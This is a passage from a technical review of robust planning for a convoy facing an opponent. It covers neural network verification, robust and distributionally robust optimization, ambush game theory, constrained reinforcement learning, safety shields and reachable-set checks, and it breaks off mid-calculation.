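Exact verification has reached 138 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the largest language model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues. Smoothing can in principle handle a network of any size, but it has to run the network thousands of times for each answer. Owners also have little help in choosing between the two, because VNN-COMP compares only tools for exact verification. Cullen and colleagues ask for comparisons that cover time, memory and how well the work divides among processors.

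Better specifications may matter more. MetaRoom, a set of 100 problems in VNN-COMP, tests whether a classifier keeps the same label when an indoor camera moves. The best tools solved 99 of them, but each problem lets the camera move only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. Covering one metre of movement along a single line would take about 50,000 such proofs.

Image generators can also describe realistic changes. In the cGAN problems, a generator draws the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers describing the surroundings. A second network uses the picture to estimate that distance. The verifier treats both as one network with five inputs and proves that the estimate stays close to the true distance. Splitting the input range is practical with five inputs instead of thousands of pixel values. The two best tools solved 20 of the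 21 problems.

For the convoy, the inputs could be flying height, light, and the size, position and pattern of a tarpaulin. The proof would have to show that the network still labels a blocked road "blocked" for every combination within the opponent's means. It would cover only the images the generator can produce, so it would leave the same gap between simulation and real roads as a test on computer-generated scenes.

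## Planning under constraints against an opponent

Even with perfect labels for all 20 segments, the planner would still have to estimate how long each segment takes, how much fuel it uses and how dangerous it is to choose the convoy's route. Because the planner searches for the best plan, it often picks one that only just stays within the limits. Small errors in the estimates matter most for such plans, and an opponent can cause these errors on purpose.

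### The plan as an optimization problem

Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the route uses segment *i* and 0 if it does not. With an estimated risk *r*ᵢ, time *t*ᵢ in hours and fuel use *f*ᵢ in litres for each segment, the planner solves

minimise Σ *r*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

subject to Σ *t*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ 6 and Σ *f*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ 200

where the chosen segments must also form a route from the depot to the clinic. Suppose the best route has an estimated time of 5.9 hours. If every segment takes just 2 percent longer than estimated, the trip takes 6.02 hours and breaks the limit.

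Searching through many routes makes this worse, because the planner favours routes whose times it has underestimated. Suppose ten routes each actually take 6.2 hours, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 hours. There is a 95 percent chance that at least one estimate falls below the six-hour limit. If one does, the planner will choose a route that appears to meet the limit, although none does.

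DARPA's *COMPASS* programme, which seeks new mathematics for defence problems, is motivated by a similar concern that defence planning often relies on "good-enough" approximations that produce fragile solutions.

### Robust optimization

Robust optimization requires the plan to stay within its limits for every value in an uncertainty set *U*, the range of values of unknown quantities that the plan must withstand:

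max over *t* in *U* of Σ *t*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ 6

For example, a convoy's route might have six segments that normally take 0.8 hours each, or 4.8 hours in total. The opponent can delay the convoy by up to 0.4 hours on any segment. If *U* allows delays on all six, the worst case is 7.2 hours and the planner rejects the route. But if the threat model limits the opponent to three teams, at most three segments can run late. The worst case is then 4.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 6.0 hours, and the route just passes.

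The planner does not have to try every combination of delays. If the opponent can delay at most *k* segments, by *d*ᵢ hours on segment *i*, the worst time for a route is the smallest value, over all *θ* ≥ 0, of

*kθ* + Σ (*t*ᵢ + max(0, *d*ᵢ − *θ*)) *x*ᵢ

In the example, *θ* = 0.4 gives 3 × 0.4 + 4.8 = 6.0 hours, as before. We need to try only zero and the possible delays as values of *θ*, so a network of 20 segments requires solving at most 21 ordinary route problems.

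This guarantee does not depend on probabilities and holds wherever the opponent places the three teams. It does not cover a fourth team, which would raise the worst case to 6.4 hours. The owner therefore has to justify the set, either from the threat model or from data, for example by conformal prediction.

### Chance constraints

An owner who can accept an occasional late arrival might use a chance constraint, a limit that the plan may break only with a small probability *ε*:

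P(Σ *t*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ 6) ≥ 1 − *ε*

If the total time follows a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, this becomes *m* + *zs* ≤ 6, where *z* is 1.64 for *ε* = 5 percent. Suppose each of the six segments takes 0.8 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the delays are independent, *s* is 0.2 × √6 = 0.49, the left side is 5.6 hours, and the convoy is late on only 0.7 percent of trips. If one rainstorm slows all six segments equally, the estimates for each segment stay the same, but *s* rises to 1.2, the left side is 6.8 hours, and the convoy is late on 16 percent of trips.

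A chance constraint also treats an arrival six minutes late and one six hours late as equally bad. The owner can address this by limiting the average time of the slowest 5 percent of trips, a measure called conditional value at risk. Both approaches still need the right probability distribution, and an opponent who knows the convoy's plan can change it.

### Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization requires the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in a set 𝒫:

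min over *P* in 𝒫 of *P*(Σ *t*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ 6) ≥ 1 − *ε*

If the owner trusts only the mean and standard deviation of the total time, 𝒫 contains every distribution with those two values, and the condition becomes

*m* + *s* × √((1 − *ε*)/*ε*) ≤ 6

For *ε* = 5 percent, the multiplier rises from 1.64 to 4.36. With independent delays, the left side is 6.9 hours, which exceeds the six-hour limit, so the planner rejects the route. The probability of a late arrival could be as high as one in seven, compared with 0.7 percent under the bell curve. An opponent could cause this by letting six out of seven trips through in 4.6 hours each and delaying the seventh until just after the limit, which would leave the mean and standard deviation almost unchanged.

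Another common choice for 𝒫 is every distribution within a certain radius of the recorded data, measured by Wasserstein distance. For the convoy, this distance is the average change in the recorded times, in hours, needed to produce the new distribution. Suppose the owner has records of 100 trips, of which ten took 5.5 hours and the rest took 4.8 hours or less. Making one of the ten late adds 0.5/100 = 0.005 hours to the distance. With a radius of 0.05 hours, or three minutes, 𝒫 therefore includes a distribution in which all ten are late.

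In *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to measure the trade-off in this kind of protection. Their planner distributed 20 military assets, such as aircraft and fuel depots, among eight bases in the Indo-Pacific. They imitated a larger radius by planning for threats more concentrated on valuable bases. At the highest concentration setting, 0.8, readiness under attack rose from 0.261 to 0.309, but the average value of the chosen bases fell by 10.7 percent. Settings up to 0.2 brought no benefit.

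They recommend settings between 0.3 and 0.5, arguing that 0.4 captures most of the gain for a 2.1 percent loss of value. But in their own results, readiness at 0.4 was 0.271, only a fifth of the way from 0.261 to 0.309.

### Planning from samples

Scenario optimization needs only samples, not a formula for the distribution. The planner draws *N* examples of road conditions from records or a simulator, then finds the best plan that stays within its limits in all of them. Suppose the plan has *d* adjustable quantities and the problem is convex, so that any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. With probability at least 1 − *b*, the plan will break its limits in at most a share *e* of future cases if

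*N* ≥ (2/*e*)(ln(1/*b*) + *d*)

For example, the owner might have to decide how much fuel and medicine to load on each of five trucks, so *d* is 10. With *e* = 0.01 and *b* = one in a million, the formula gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,800 samples. Making *b* a thousand times smaller adds only about 1,400 samples. The number of samples does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on how many quantities are uncertain.

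Choosing a route is not a convex problem, because half of one route and half of another do not make a route, but a simpler argument covers this case. A route that breaks its limits in more than 1 percent of cases has a probability of at most 0.99ᴺ of staying within them in all *N* samples. With 20 segments there are at most 2²⁰ routes, or about a million, so the chance that any such route passes all *N* samples is at most 2²⁰ × 0.99ᴺ. About 2,750 samples bring this below one in a million.

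All the samples must come from the conditions the convoy will meet. At one mission a day, collecting 4,800 samples would take 13 years, so the owner will probably use a simulator, and the guarantee will then apply only to the simulated roads. The opponent can also change the distribution after the owner has drawn the samples. If the opponent interferes with three missions in ten, the share of missions that break their limits could rise from 1 percent to 30.7 percent (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100).

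Norris and colleagues suggest that 5 to 20 well-chosen scenarios are enough. When threats were concentrated on valuable bases, their planner beat a simple rule (fill the most valuable base first) by 19.8 percent with 5 scenarios and by 9.9 percent with 100. But they scored each plan on the same scenarios used to make it. The larger gain with 5 scenarios may therefore reflect only overfitting, so it is not evidence that 5 would be enough to protect a real mission.

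### An opponent who chooses where to wait

The methods described so far produce a single plan, which an observant opponent can learn. Game theory treats the opponent as a player who responds to the convoy's habits. Suppose there are two routes and the opponent can ambush only one per mission. An ambush has a 40 percent chance of destroying the convoy on route A and a 20 percent chance on route B. A convoy that always takes B faces a 20 percent risk once the opponent notices the pattern.

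If the convoy instead takes A with probability *p*, its risk is 0.4*p* when the opponent waits on A and 0.2(1 − *p*) when the opponent waits on B. The owner wants the smallest *v* that satisfies

0.4*p* ≤ *v* and 0.2(1 − *p*) ≤ *v*

The two risks are equal at *p* = 1/3, which gives a risk of 13.3 percent wherever the opponent waits. If the convoy chooses its route by tossing a coin, an opponent who waits on A destroys it with probability 20 percent, which is no better than always taking B.

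This is a linear program, a problem whose goal and limits are all weighted sums of adjustable quantities. It stays manageable on the full network. If the opponent can ambush one segment, the planner needs only 20 numbers, the probabilities of using each segment. A six-hour limit on every trip is harder to include, because these probabilities determine only the average trip time.

The 13.3 percent figure holds even if the opponent knows the value of *p*, but only if the opponent never learns which route the convoy will take that day. Suppose the opponent finds out in time with probability *q*, perhaps from a driver's phone. The risk is then 13.3 × (1 + *q*) percent, which reaches 20 percent at *q* = 1/2. If leaks are more likely than that, always taking B is safer than choosing at random.

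### Wrong beliefs about the opponent

Now suppose intelligence reports indicate a 90 percent chance that the opponent is waiting on B. Route A then appears to carry a risk of 0.1 × 40 = 4 percent, compared with 18 percent on B. A planner that relies on the reports will always take A. If the opponent staged the activity on B and is waiting on A, the real risk is 40 percent.

The owner can partly follow the reports by taking A half the time, which gives a risk of 11 percent if the reports are right and at most 20 percent if they are wrong. The mix that ignores the reports gives 13.3 percent in both cases. Whether lowering the risk by 2.3 percentage points justifies possibly raising it by up to 6.7 depends on how easily the opponent could have faked the reports.

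Norris and colleagues tested this kind of deception with 20 assets and five bases. The ordinary planner uses only its initial estimate of where attacks will occur. The robust planner makes a plan, calculates how an opponent who sees it would shift the attacks, and plans again, up to ten times. The table gives the planners' efficiency scores, which combine readiness, geographic coverage and cost, when the opponent sees the whole plan and responds.

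| Initial belief | Ordinary plan | Robust plan |
|---|---|---|
| Equal threat at every base | 0.0645 | 0.0645 |
| Threat mainly at the most valuable base | 0.0645 | 0.0272 |
| Threats at the two most valuable bases | 0.0645 | 0.0256 |
| 95% chance of no attack, 5% chance of a severe one on the most valuable base | 0.0224 | 0.0576 |

With the deceptive belief in the last row, the ordinary planner put everything at the most valuable base. Its score fell by 64 percent, from 0.0623 when the opponent saw nothing to 0.0224. The robust plan scored more than twice that. But with the two beliefs in the middle rows, the robust planner moved back towards the threatened bases as it replanned and scored less than half as much as the ordinary one.

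Even the good result depends on limiting the simulated opponent to a fixed list of attacks. The robust planner moved the assets to the second most valuable base, which none of the listed attacks struck. In a separate comparison on two larger maps, a plain worst-case planner did better than the robust one, with readiness under attack of 0.338 versus 0.320 in the Indo-Pacific and 0.337 versus 0.312 in Europe.

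An owner can also be wrong about how much the opponent can do. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, choose the decision with the best worst case:

*d*\* = arg max over *d* of [ min over *a*′ within *ε* of *a* of *U*(*d*, *a*′) ]

Here *U* is the value of decision *d*, *a* is a quantity that may be disturbed, and *ε* now stands for the size of the largest possible disturbance. They prove that a larger *ε* can never raise the guaranteed value. An owner who underestimates *ε* will therefore think a decision safer than it is. In the earlier delay example, an owner who expects two teams calculates a worst case of 5.6 hours, but three teams can raise it to 6.0.

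Overestimating *ε* is also harmful. In tests on synthetic data, planning for disturbances of 0.1 worked best when the real ones were that small, and planning for 0.3 or 0.5 worked better when they reached 0.3. On knee arthritis data, planning for a disturbance of 20, which was far too large, made results worse. Similarly, a convoy owner who plans for a dozen ambush teams may find no acceptable route and keep the convoy at the depot.

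Harikumar and colleagues developed their method mainly to decide which information to collect next. If the drone has battery power for one more photograph, the usual approach picks the one that most helps identify the best route on current estimates, while theirs picks the one that most helps identify the route with the best worst case. In their synthetic tests, their method's decisions held up better under disturbance and changed less often as data came in, but the usual approach was more accurate without disturbance. They did not test the method against a thinking opponent or on military data.

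### Why attacker-defender problems are hard

Planners often have to defend a network before the opponent attacks it. Suppose the owner can guard three of the 20 segments, the opponent then blocks three of the others, and the convoy takes the best route left. There are 1,140 ways to place the guards and 680 ways to attack each placement, which makes 775,200 route problems, and a laptop can solve them all. With 200 segments, ten guards and ten roadblocks, there are about 3 × 10³², far too many to try.

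Finding the most damaging set of roads to block is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems that arise in verifying neural networks. Choosing where to place guards is harder still, because even checking that a proposed placement keeps the route under six hours requires the planner to rule out every possible attack.

A practical method builds a list of attacks. The planner finds the best guards against the attacks on the list, searches for an attack that defeats them, adds it to the list and repeats. When an exact search finds no attack that does more damage than those on the list, the guards are optimal. The list only grows, so the method cannot cycle, unlike the replanning by Norris and colleagues, which sometimes did. But in the worst case it may have to list an enormous number of attacks.

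### What the 2026 proofs change

In November 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that settled two major questions about linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that mathematicians already had algorithms whose running time grows moderately with the size of the problem. However, the number of arithmetic operations in those algorithms could grow with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that its number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

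The other proof disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The acceptable plans of a linear program form a many-sided shape, and the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture held that a reasonably short path always connects any two corners. Since it is false, the textbook simplex method cannot be fast on every problem. Huiberts sees little practical relevance in this, because the smallest shape in the proof has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions and real simplex software does not follow the textbook method. The convoy's small linear programs were already easy to solve before either proof.

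*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem closer to the convoy's, optimal play in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games, two opponents take turns, chance plays a part and both see everything. In October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) had listed only slower, quasi-polynomial algorithms for such games. The new algorithm could help when both sides can watch the roads from the air, but an ambush is hidden from the convoy, so the game no longer has perfect information.

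According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. The AI-generated papers that Fortnow lists include a direct proof for one such problem, vertex cover. In the convoy example, the owner wants to put checkpoints at as few junctions as possible so that every road segment has one on at least one end. A simple method repeatedly picks a segment with no checkpoint at either end and puts checkpoints at both. It never uses more than twice the minimum, because any solution needs a separate checkpoint for each segment picked. The direct proof shows that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two, such as 1.99, is NP-hard.

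This applies to networks in general, but road maps are easier than most. If roads meet only at junctions, with no bridges or tunnels, the network is planar, and efficient algorithms can get as close to the minimum as the owner wants. A planner should therefore look for special structure before concluding that a problem is too hard to approximate.

Nobody has ruled out a fast algorithm for all these NP-hard problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that none of the results released on 6 October brings the P versus NP question closer to an answer. Later that month, OpenAI said that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, the logic problem used earlier to show that verification is hard, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Independent researchers were still examining the claim in late October, according to Science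 Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). If the disproof holds up, planners can no longer use the hypothesis to argue that an exact method must be that slow.

### Learned solvers

A learned solver is a neural network that has been trained on many planning problems and outputs a plan directly, often in milliseconds. This speed matters when a bridge closes and the convoy has to replan on a small computer. But training usually penalises broken limits only on average, so the network may return an infeasible plan, one that breaks a limit. If a plan has an independent 99 percent chance of satisfying each of 20 limits, it has only an 82 percent chance of satisfying all of them.

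For the basic route problem, software can check a learned plan almost instantly by adding up its hours and litres, and call a slower conventional solver if the plan breaks a limit. It can also calculate how much better any other plan could be, at most. If a simplified version of the problem shows that no route has a risk below 8 percent, a learned plan with a risk of 9 percent is at most one percentage point from the best.

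Checking a plan is much harder when it has to withstand an attack. For the three delay teams, the planner can add up the three largest delays on the route. For guards on a large network, it has to search for the worst attack, which may take more time than the learned solver saved. An opponent with a copy of the solver can also look for road conditions that make it fail, and so force the convoy to wait for the conventional solver at a place the opponent has chosen.

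Speed alone also doesn't show that a plan is good. Norris and colleagues' robust planner took less than a millisecond for 200 assets and 30 bases because it ranks the bases by a simple score instead of searching for the best combination. It is not a learned solver, but like one, it gives no measure of how far its plan is from the best one.

### Adaptive opponents and missing moves

Planners still need fast methods for large networks where the opponent hides, watches and adapts, and it is an open question which algorithms suit such games. *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (Nadis, 2026) describes research at MIT in which an overlooked class of algorithms did much better than expected against better-trained opponents in certain games. Planning becomes harder when the convoy can change its route at every junction, because the planner then needs a policy, a rule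 that maps what the convoy observes to what it does.

Guaranteeing a result is harder when the model of the opponent is wrong. Mixing the two routes still works fairly well if the model has the wrong probabilities. If an ambush on A destroys the convoy 60 percent of the time instead of 40, the worst-case risk rises from 13.3 to 20 percent, because the convoy takes A on only a third of its missions. Mixing works badly if the model omits a move, such as ambushing both routes at once. The risk is then 26.7 percent, and always taking B would have been safer. Distributionally robust methods cover errors in probabilities, but only within a set that the owner has to choose. No method can protect against every action an opponent might invent, so a useful guarantee would have to specify how quickly the risk grows as the opponent departs from the model.

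DARPA is looking for new ways to formulate such problems. DARPA's *COMPASS Workshop Agenda* (2025) includes the example of evacuating civilians from South Korea during a war, when planners must decide where to open assembly points and how much risk to accept without knowing where the enemy will strike. One talk presented research on how a player with better information can steer an opponent's behaviour. COMPASS pays for one person to work on each idea for a year, up to $300,000. Each project must deliver a new formulation of a defence problem and a list of the mathematical problems still to be solved, so a planner that the convoy could use would come later.

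## Learning to act within limits over time

Engineers often use reinforcement learning to obtain policies, which let the convoy change its route along the way. The software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Limits make this harder, because the software may have to break a limit to learn which actions break it.

### Rewards, costs and a limit

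A constrained Markov decision process is the standard model for such tasks. It consists of states (the convoy's position, its fuel, the drone's latest labels), actions (drive on, wait, turn back) and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each step earns a reward *r* and may incur a cost *c*, such as 1 for running into a roadblock. The software looks for the policy that solves

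maximise E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ*c*ₜ] ≤ *b*

Here E is the average over all the ways a mission could go, *b* is the limit, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less. Discounting can hide late failures. With γ = 0.99, a roadblock at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a roadblock at the start, so a policy that fails at that step on 7 percent of missions still meets a limit of 1 percent. If missions have a fixed end, the owner can avoid this by not discounting the cost.

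Suppose the convoy can cross a bridge, which earns 10 points on average and has a 4 percent chance of failure, or take a safe detour, which earns 6. If the overall chance of failure can be at most 1 percent, the best policy crosses the bridge a quarter of the time and earns 7 points on average.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. It trains the policy to maximise

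reward − *λ* × (cost − *b*)

where the multiplier *λ* is the price of each unit of cost. The method has four steps:

1. Start with *λ* = 0.
2. Find the policy with the highest score at the current price.
3. Measure that policy's cost. Change *λ* by a step size times (cost − *b*), but never let it fall below zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In the example, the bridge has the higher score as long as *λ* is below 100. With a step size of 1,000, each round on the bridge raises *λ* by 1,000 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 30, and each round on the detour lowers it by 10. The convoy therefore takes the bridge in the first four rounds, when *λ* is 0, 30, 60 and 90. If a round is 100 missions, the expected number of failures over those four rounds is 16, and the limit allows four.

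After that, *λ* cycles through 120, 110, 100 and 90. If ties go to the detour, the convoy takes the bridge in every fourth round. The average risk is then exactly 1 percent, but each round's policy has a risk of either 4 percent or zero, so the policy that training produces depends on when it stops. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, and *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes a way to dampen the swings. *ProSh* (2025) points out that Lagrangian methods still give no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the final policy.

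The method does have a sound basis in theory. At *λ* = 100, bridge and detour both score 7, which is also the reward of the best policy within the limit. This agreement is called strong duality. Paternain and colleagues proved that it holds for ordinary constrained reinforcement learning under mild conditions.

### What an average limit allows

Suppose a policy fails whenever the opponent jams its radio link. If jamming occurs on one mission in 100 during training, the policy meets a 1 percent limit on failures. If the opponent then jams every mission, the policy fails every time. The policy meets the limit only if jamming is no more frequent than it was in training, and the opponent decides how often to jam.

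A robust constrained decision process requires the limit to hold for every model in an uncertainty set, as robust optimization does for a single decision. If the set includes jamming rates of up to 5 percent, the policy may fail on at most 20 percent of jammed missions, because 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If the opponent might jam every mission, the policy may fail on at most 1 percent of them.

### Why the price can mislead

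Strong duality can fail in robust constrained Markov decision processes. The usual proof combines the reward and the weighted cost into one score for one environment. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) explains that this step fails when the reward and the cost have different worst cases, since there may be no single environment that produces both.

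*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example. In a convoy version, a truck earns one point for each step on the road and one safety credit for each step at a lookout. From the road it can try to reach a lookout, and an opponent can set the chance of success anywhere between 25 and 75 percent. The truck then returns to the road. Frequent success is the worst case for points, because the truck earns none at a lookout, but rare success is the worst case for credits.

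Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a requirement of 1 credit, which no policy can guarantee because the maximum is 2/9. Their formulas also give a gap for requirements that a policy can meet. With γ = 0.5 and a requirement of 0.1 credits, the best policy tries for a lookout on 42 percent of its steps on the road and earns 1.727 points, while the Lagrangian calculation gives 1.755. With the Lagrange multiplier from this calculation, always trying and never trying both score higher than the correct policy, so the method favours one of the two extremes.

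The truck can close this gap by choosing between the extremes at random before each mission. If it always tries on 45 percent of missions and never tries on the rest, it earns 1.755 points and averages 0.1 credits. But it uses no lookout on 55 percent of its missions, so it meets the requirement only on average.

### Algorithms that avoid duality

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, present an algorithm called RNPG that does not need to find the right price. It calculates the worst-case value *J*₀ of the quantity to minimise, such as delivery time, and the worst-case cost *J*ᵢ for each limit *b*ᵢ. At each step it improves the policy on whichever of these is largest:

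*J*₀/*λ*, *J*₁ − *b*₁, *J*₂ − *b*₂, …

Here *λ* is a fixed number, set to 50 in the experiments, which is large enough to give priority to correcting a badly broken limit. On a test problem with six states, RNPG found a policy within the limit in 49 seconds. EpiRC-PGS, an algorithm Kitamura and colleagues proposed in 2024, ran for 191 to 290 seconds without finding one.

The proof that RNPG works needs three assumptions: the best policy must stay within the limits by a known margin, one policy must be best from every starting state, and γ times the probability of any event in the field must be less than its probability in the simulator. With γ = 0.99, an ambush that has a 10 percent probability in the simulator can have a probability of at most about 10.1 percent in the field. RNPG worked in experiments that did not check this condition, but the proof does not cover an opponent who doubles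 the number of ambushes.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, also switches between goals. If the policy breaks a limit by more than a tolerance, RRPO adjusts the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise it adjusts the policy to increase the reward, and it keeps a record of the best acceptable policy so far. In a grid world, RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe on slippery ground, while a version that ignored uncertainty learned the shortest path.

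RRPO's guarantee requires accurate worst-case estimates and a minimum probability of visiting every state under every policy. A simulator can meet the second condition by starting missions in random places, which a real convoy can't do. The guarantee also allows an error in both the reward and the limits that grows with the differences between the models in the set, so it is weakest against an opponent with many options. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) extends this family of methods to limits on long-run average cost, which suit an ongoing convoy service better than a single mission.

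Some guarantees in this field have turned out to be wrong. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give an example with three states and two possible environments in which a standard method of gradual improvement gets stuck near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. The 2024 paper on EpiRC-PGS now opens with an erratum that withdraws its main result, the guarantee for that method.

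The 2026 paper also proves that it can be NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets all the limits in every environment in the set. The proof uses a separate limit for each condition of a 3-SAT problem, so it doesn't show that the decision is hard for a convoy with three limits. But unless all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, the assumptions behind RNPG's guarantee must exclude some robust constrained problems.

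### Attacks on what the convoy observes

An opponent can also alter what the convoy observes without changing the road. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) measures the effectiveness of such an attack by the increase in expected cost and its stealthiness by the increase in reward. A strong attacker raises the cost while keeping the reward high, because a drop in reward could alert the operators. For example, an attack might make a dangerous shortcut look clear. If the average trip gets half an hour shorter while the failure rate rises from 1 to 9 percent, an owner who monitors only delivery times will see an improvement.

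The attacker can also spread the damage over a whole mission. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) therefore considers an attacker who alters a sequence of observations to make the system unsafe at some point before the mission ends. Certifying each photograph separately does not rule this out, because several small detours can together use up the fuel.

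*TCRL* (2026) concerns alterations that depend on one another over time, such as errors that shift every position reading in the same direction. Averaging does not remove them. TCRL trains a policy against the worst alterations of this kind it can find and estimates the worst-case cost from each state. In experiments, it defended effectively against these alterations and stayed safe under independent ones. As with adversarially trained classifiers, a better search could still find an attack that training missed.

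### Surveillance with an unknown threat

In *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, Choi and Li (2025) simulated an uncrewed aircraft that alternates between sensing and moving among 12 locations. Each location has one of three types of threat, which the aircraft does not know at first. The aircraft can sense in four ways, which differ in how much information they yield and in the risk of exposure to the enemy.

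They compared three planners. The nominal planner assumes the most probable threat at each location. The static robust planner always prepares for the worst of the three types. The adaptive planner prepares for the worst type that still fits its observations. The table shows averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

| Planner | Information reward | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
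| Static robust | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
| Adaptive robust | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |

The static planner was the most cautious but had more than twice as many exposures as the adaptive one. It always used the sensing method that is safest when the threat is unknown, whereas the adaptive planner learned which method was safest at each location. When threats were less regular, the adaptive planner's advantage shrank, with 77 exposures compared with 88 for the static planner and 109 for the nominal one. In the first experiment, the adaptive planner took 32 milliseconds per step to replan, which is fast enough to use in flight.

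These results provide little evidence about whether a planner can keep within a limit, because nothing caps the number of exposures. Each exposure only lowers the reward, by an amount that Choi and Li chose. Even the best planner was exposed on about 4 percent of its sensing steps, which would be far too many if each exposure could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

The simulated threats also follow fixed probabilities and do not try to mislead the planner. Once the adaptive planner has ruled out a threat type at a location, it never considers that type there again. A patient opponent could exploit this by behaving harmlessly at first.

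### Shields and learned penalties

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a shield as a restriction on a system's actions during both learning and use. Unlike a Lagrangian penalty, which only discourages unsafe actions, a shield blocks them. Shields have usually required the exact probabilities of the events that affect safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes shields that need only a range for each probability.

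Their shield starts each mission with a failure budget, such as 1 percent. Before each step, it calculates how much of the budget each choice would use if every probability took its worst value within its range. Suppose the bridge's risk is at most 4 percent. Always crossing would use 4 percent, so the shield forbids it, but it allows crossing with probability 1/4, which uses 1 percent. The convoy therefore keeps to its limit from the first training mission, whereas the Lagrangian method broke it for four rounds.

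Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the shield allows meets the limit for all probabilities within the ranges. They also proved that the shield does not exclude the best safe policy if its risk calculations are exact.

The ranges come from repeated trials in a simulator. Suppose the model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and the owner wants 95 percent confidence that all the ranges are correct. If an action taken in a given state never leads to failure in *N* trials, the upper end of the range for its probability of failure is about 10.6/*N*. Bringing that below 1 percent takes about 1,060 trials.

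The researchers tested the shield on two versions of each of three small problems, including a Pacman game, using 10 to 20,000 trials per action and state. The shield met the required safety level whenever they could build it, but in one Pacman version the ranges from small samples were too wide to build it. A shield based on single best estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level when the number of trials was small or moderate. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is much stronger evidence of safety than the tests.

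A penalty does not need these ranges, so it is easier to use on large problems. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* combines the two approaches by applying a penalty during training and correcting unsafe commands during operation. The correction is similar to a control barrier function, which keeps a system within a set of safe states. But neither approach protects the convoy from false observations. If a disguise makes a blocked bridge look clear, the shield applies the budget for a clear bridge.

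### Safety in every mission without staying at the depot

A limit that must hold in every mission allows no chance of failure. Failure-free trials can't show that the risk is zero, because they only put an upper bound on it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address this by assuming that any event that can happen has at least some minimum probability. That assumption is hard to justify when an opponent can hold back an ambush throughout the trials. Such limits therefore have to rest on facts the opponent can't change, like a truck's stopping distance.

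Learning without dangerous trials is also an unsolved problem. Training in a simulator keeps people out of danger, but any guarantee that the system stays within its limits covers only simulated roads. A convoy that avoids a risky bridge collects no real data about it. Researchers need a way to combine thousands of simulated trials with a few real ones and still provide that guarantee when an opponent's behaviour causes part of the difference between simulation and reality.

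Methods can also be too cautious to be useful. If trials show only that the bridge's risk is at most 10 percent, a shield with a budget of 1 percent lets the convoy cross on only one mission in ten, even if the true risk is 0.5 percent. A convoy could meet any limit on roadblocks by never leaving the depot, so the owner must also set a minimum share of missions that reach the clinic. If the estimated ranges of risk are wide, there may be no policy that meets both requirements.

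## Verifying the whole system and falling back when it leaves its limits

A truck's stopping distance depends on its speed, its brakes and the road surface. An opponent has much less influence over these than over camera images, so braking is a good place to start proving that a whole system is safe. Proofs about a single network cover one output at a time, but a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next situation. Sound components can still form an unsound combination, and the National Academies describe checking the combination as a major part of verifying complex systems.

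### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state a system could be in at a given time. To prove that a truck never hits a roadblock, a verifier computes this set step by step and checks that it never includes a collision.

Suppose a learned controller drives the lead truck towards a roadblock 40 to 42 metres ahead, at 11.5 to 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h). Once a second, a neural network reads the distance and speed and sets the brakes. The verifier first bounds the network's output, and finds that it slows the truck by between 2.4 and 3 m/s² from any state in that range. After one second the shortest possible distance is 40 − 12 + 2.4/2 = 29.2 metres, and the highest possible speed is 12 − 2.4 = 9.6 metres per second. The verifier then bounds the output for the new range and repeats the calculation. If the bounds on braking stay the same, the results are:

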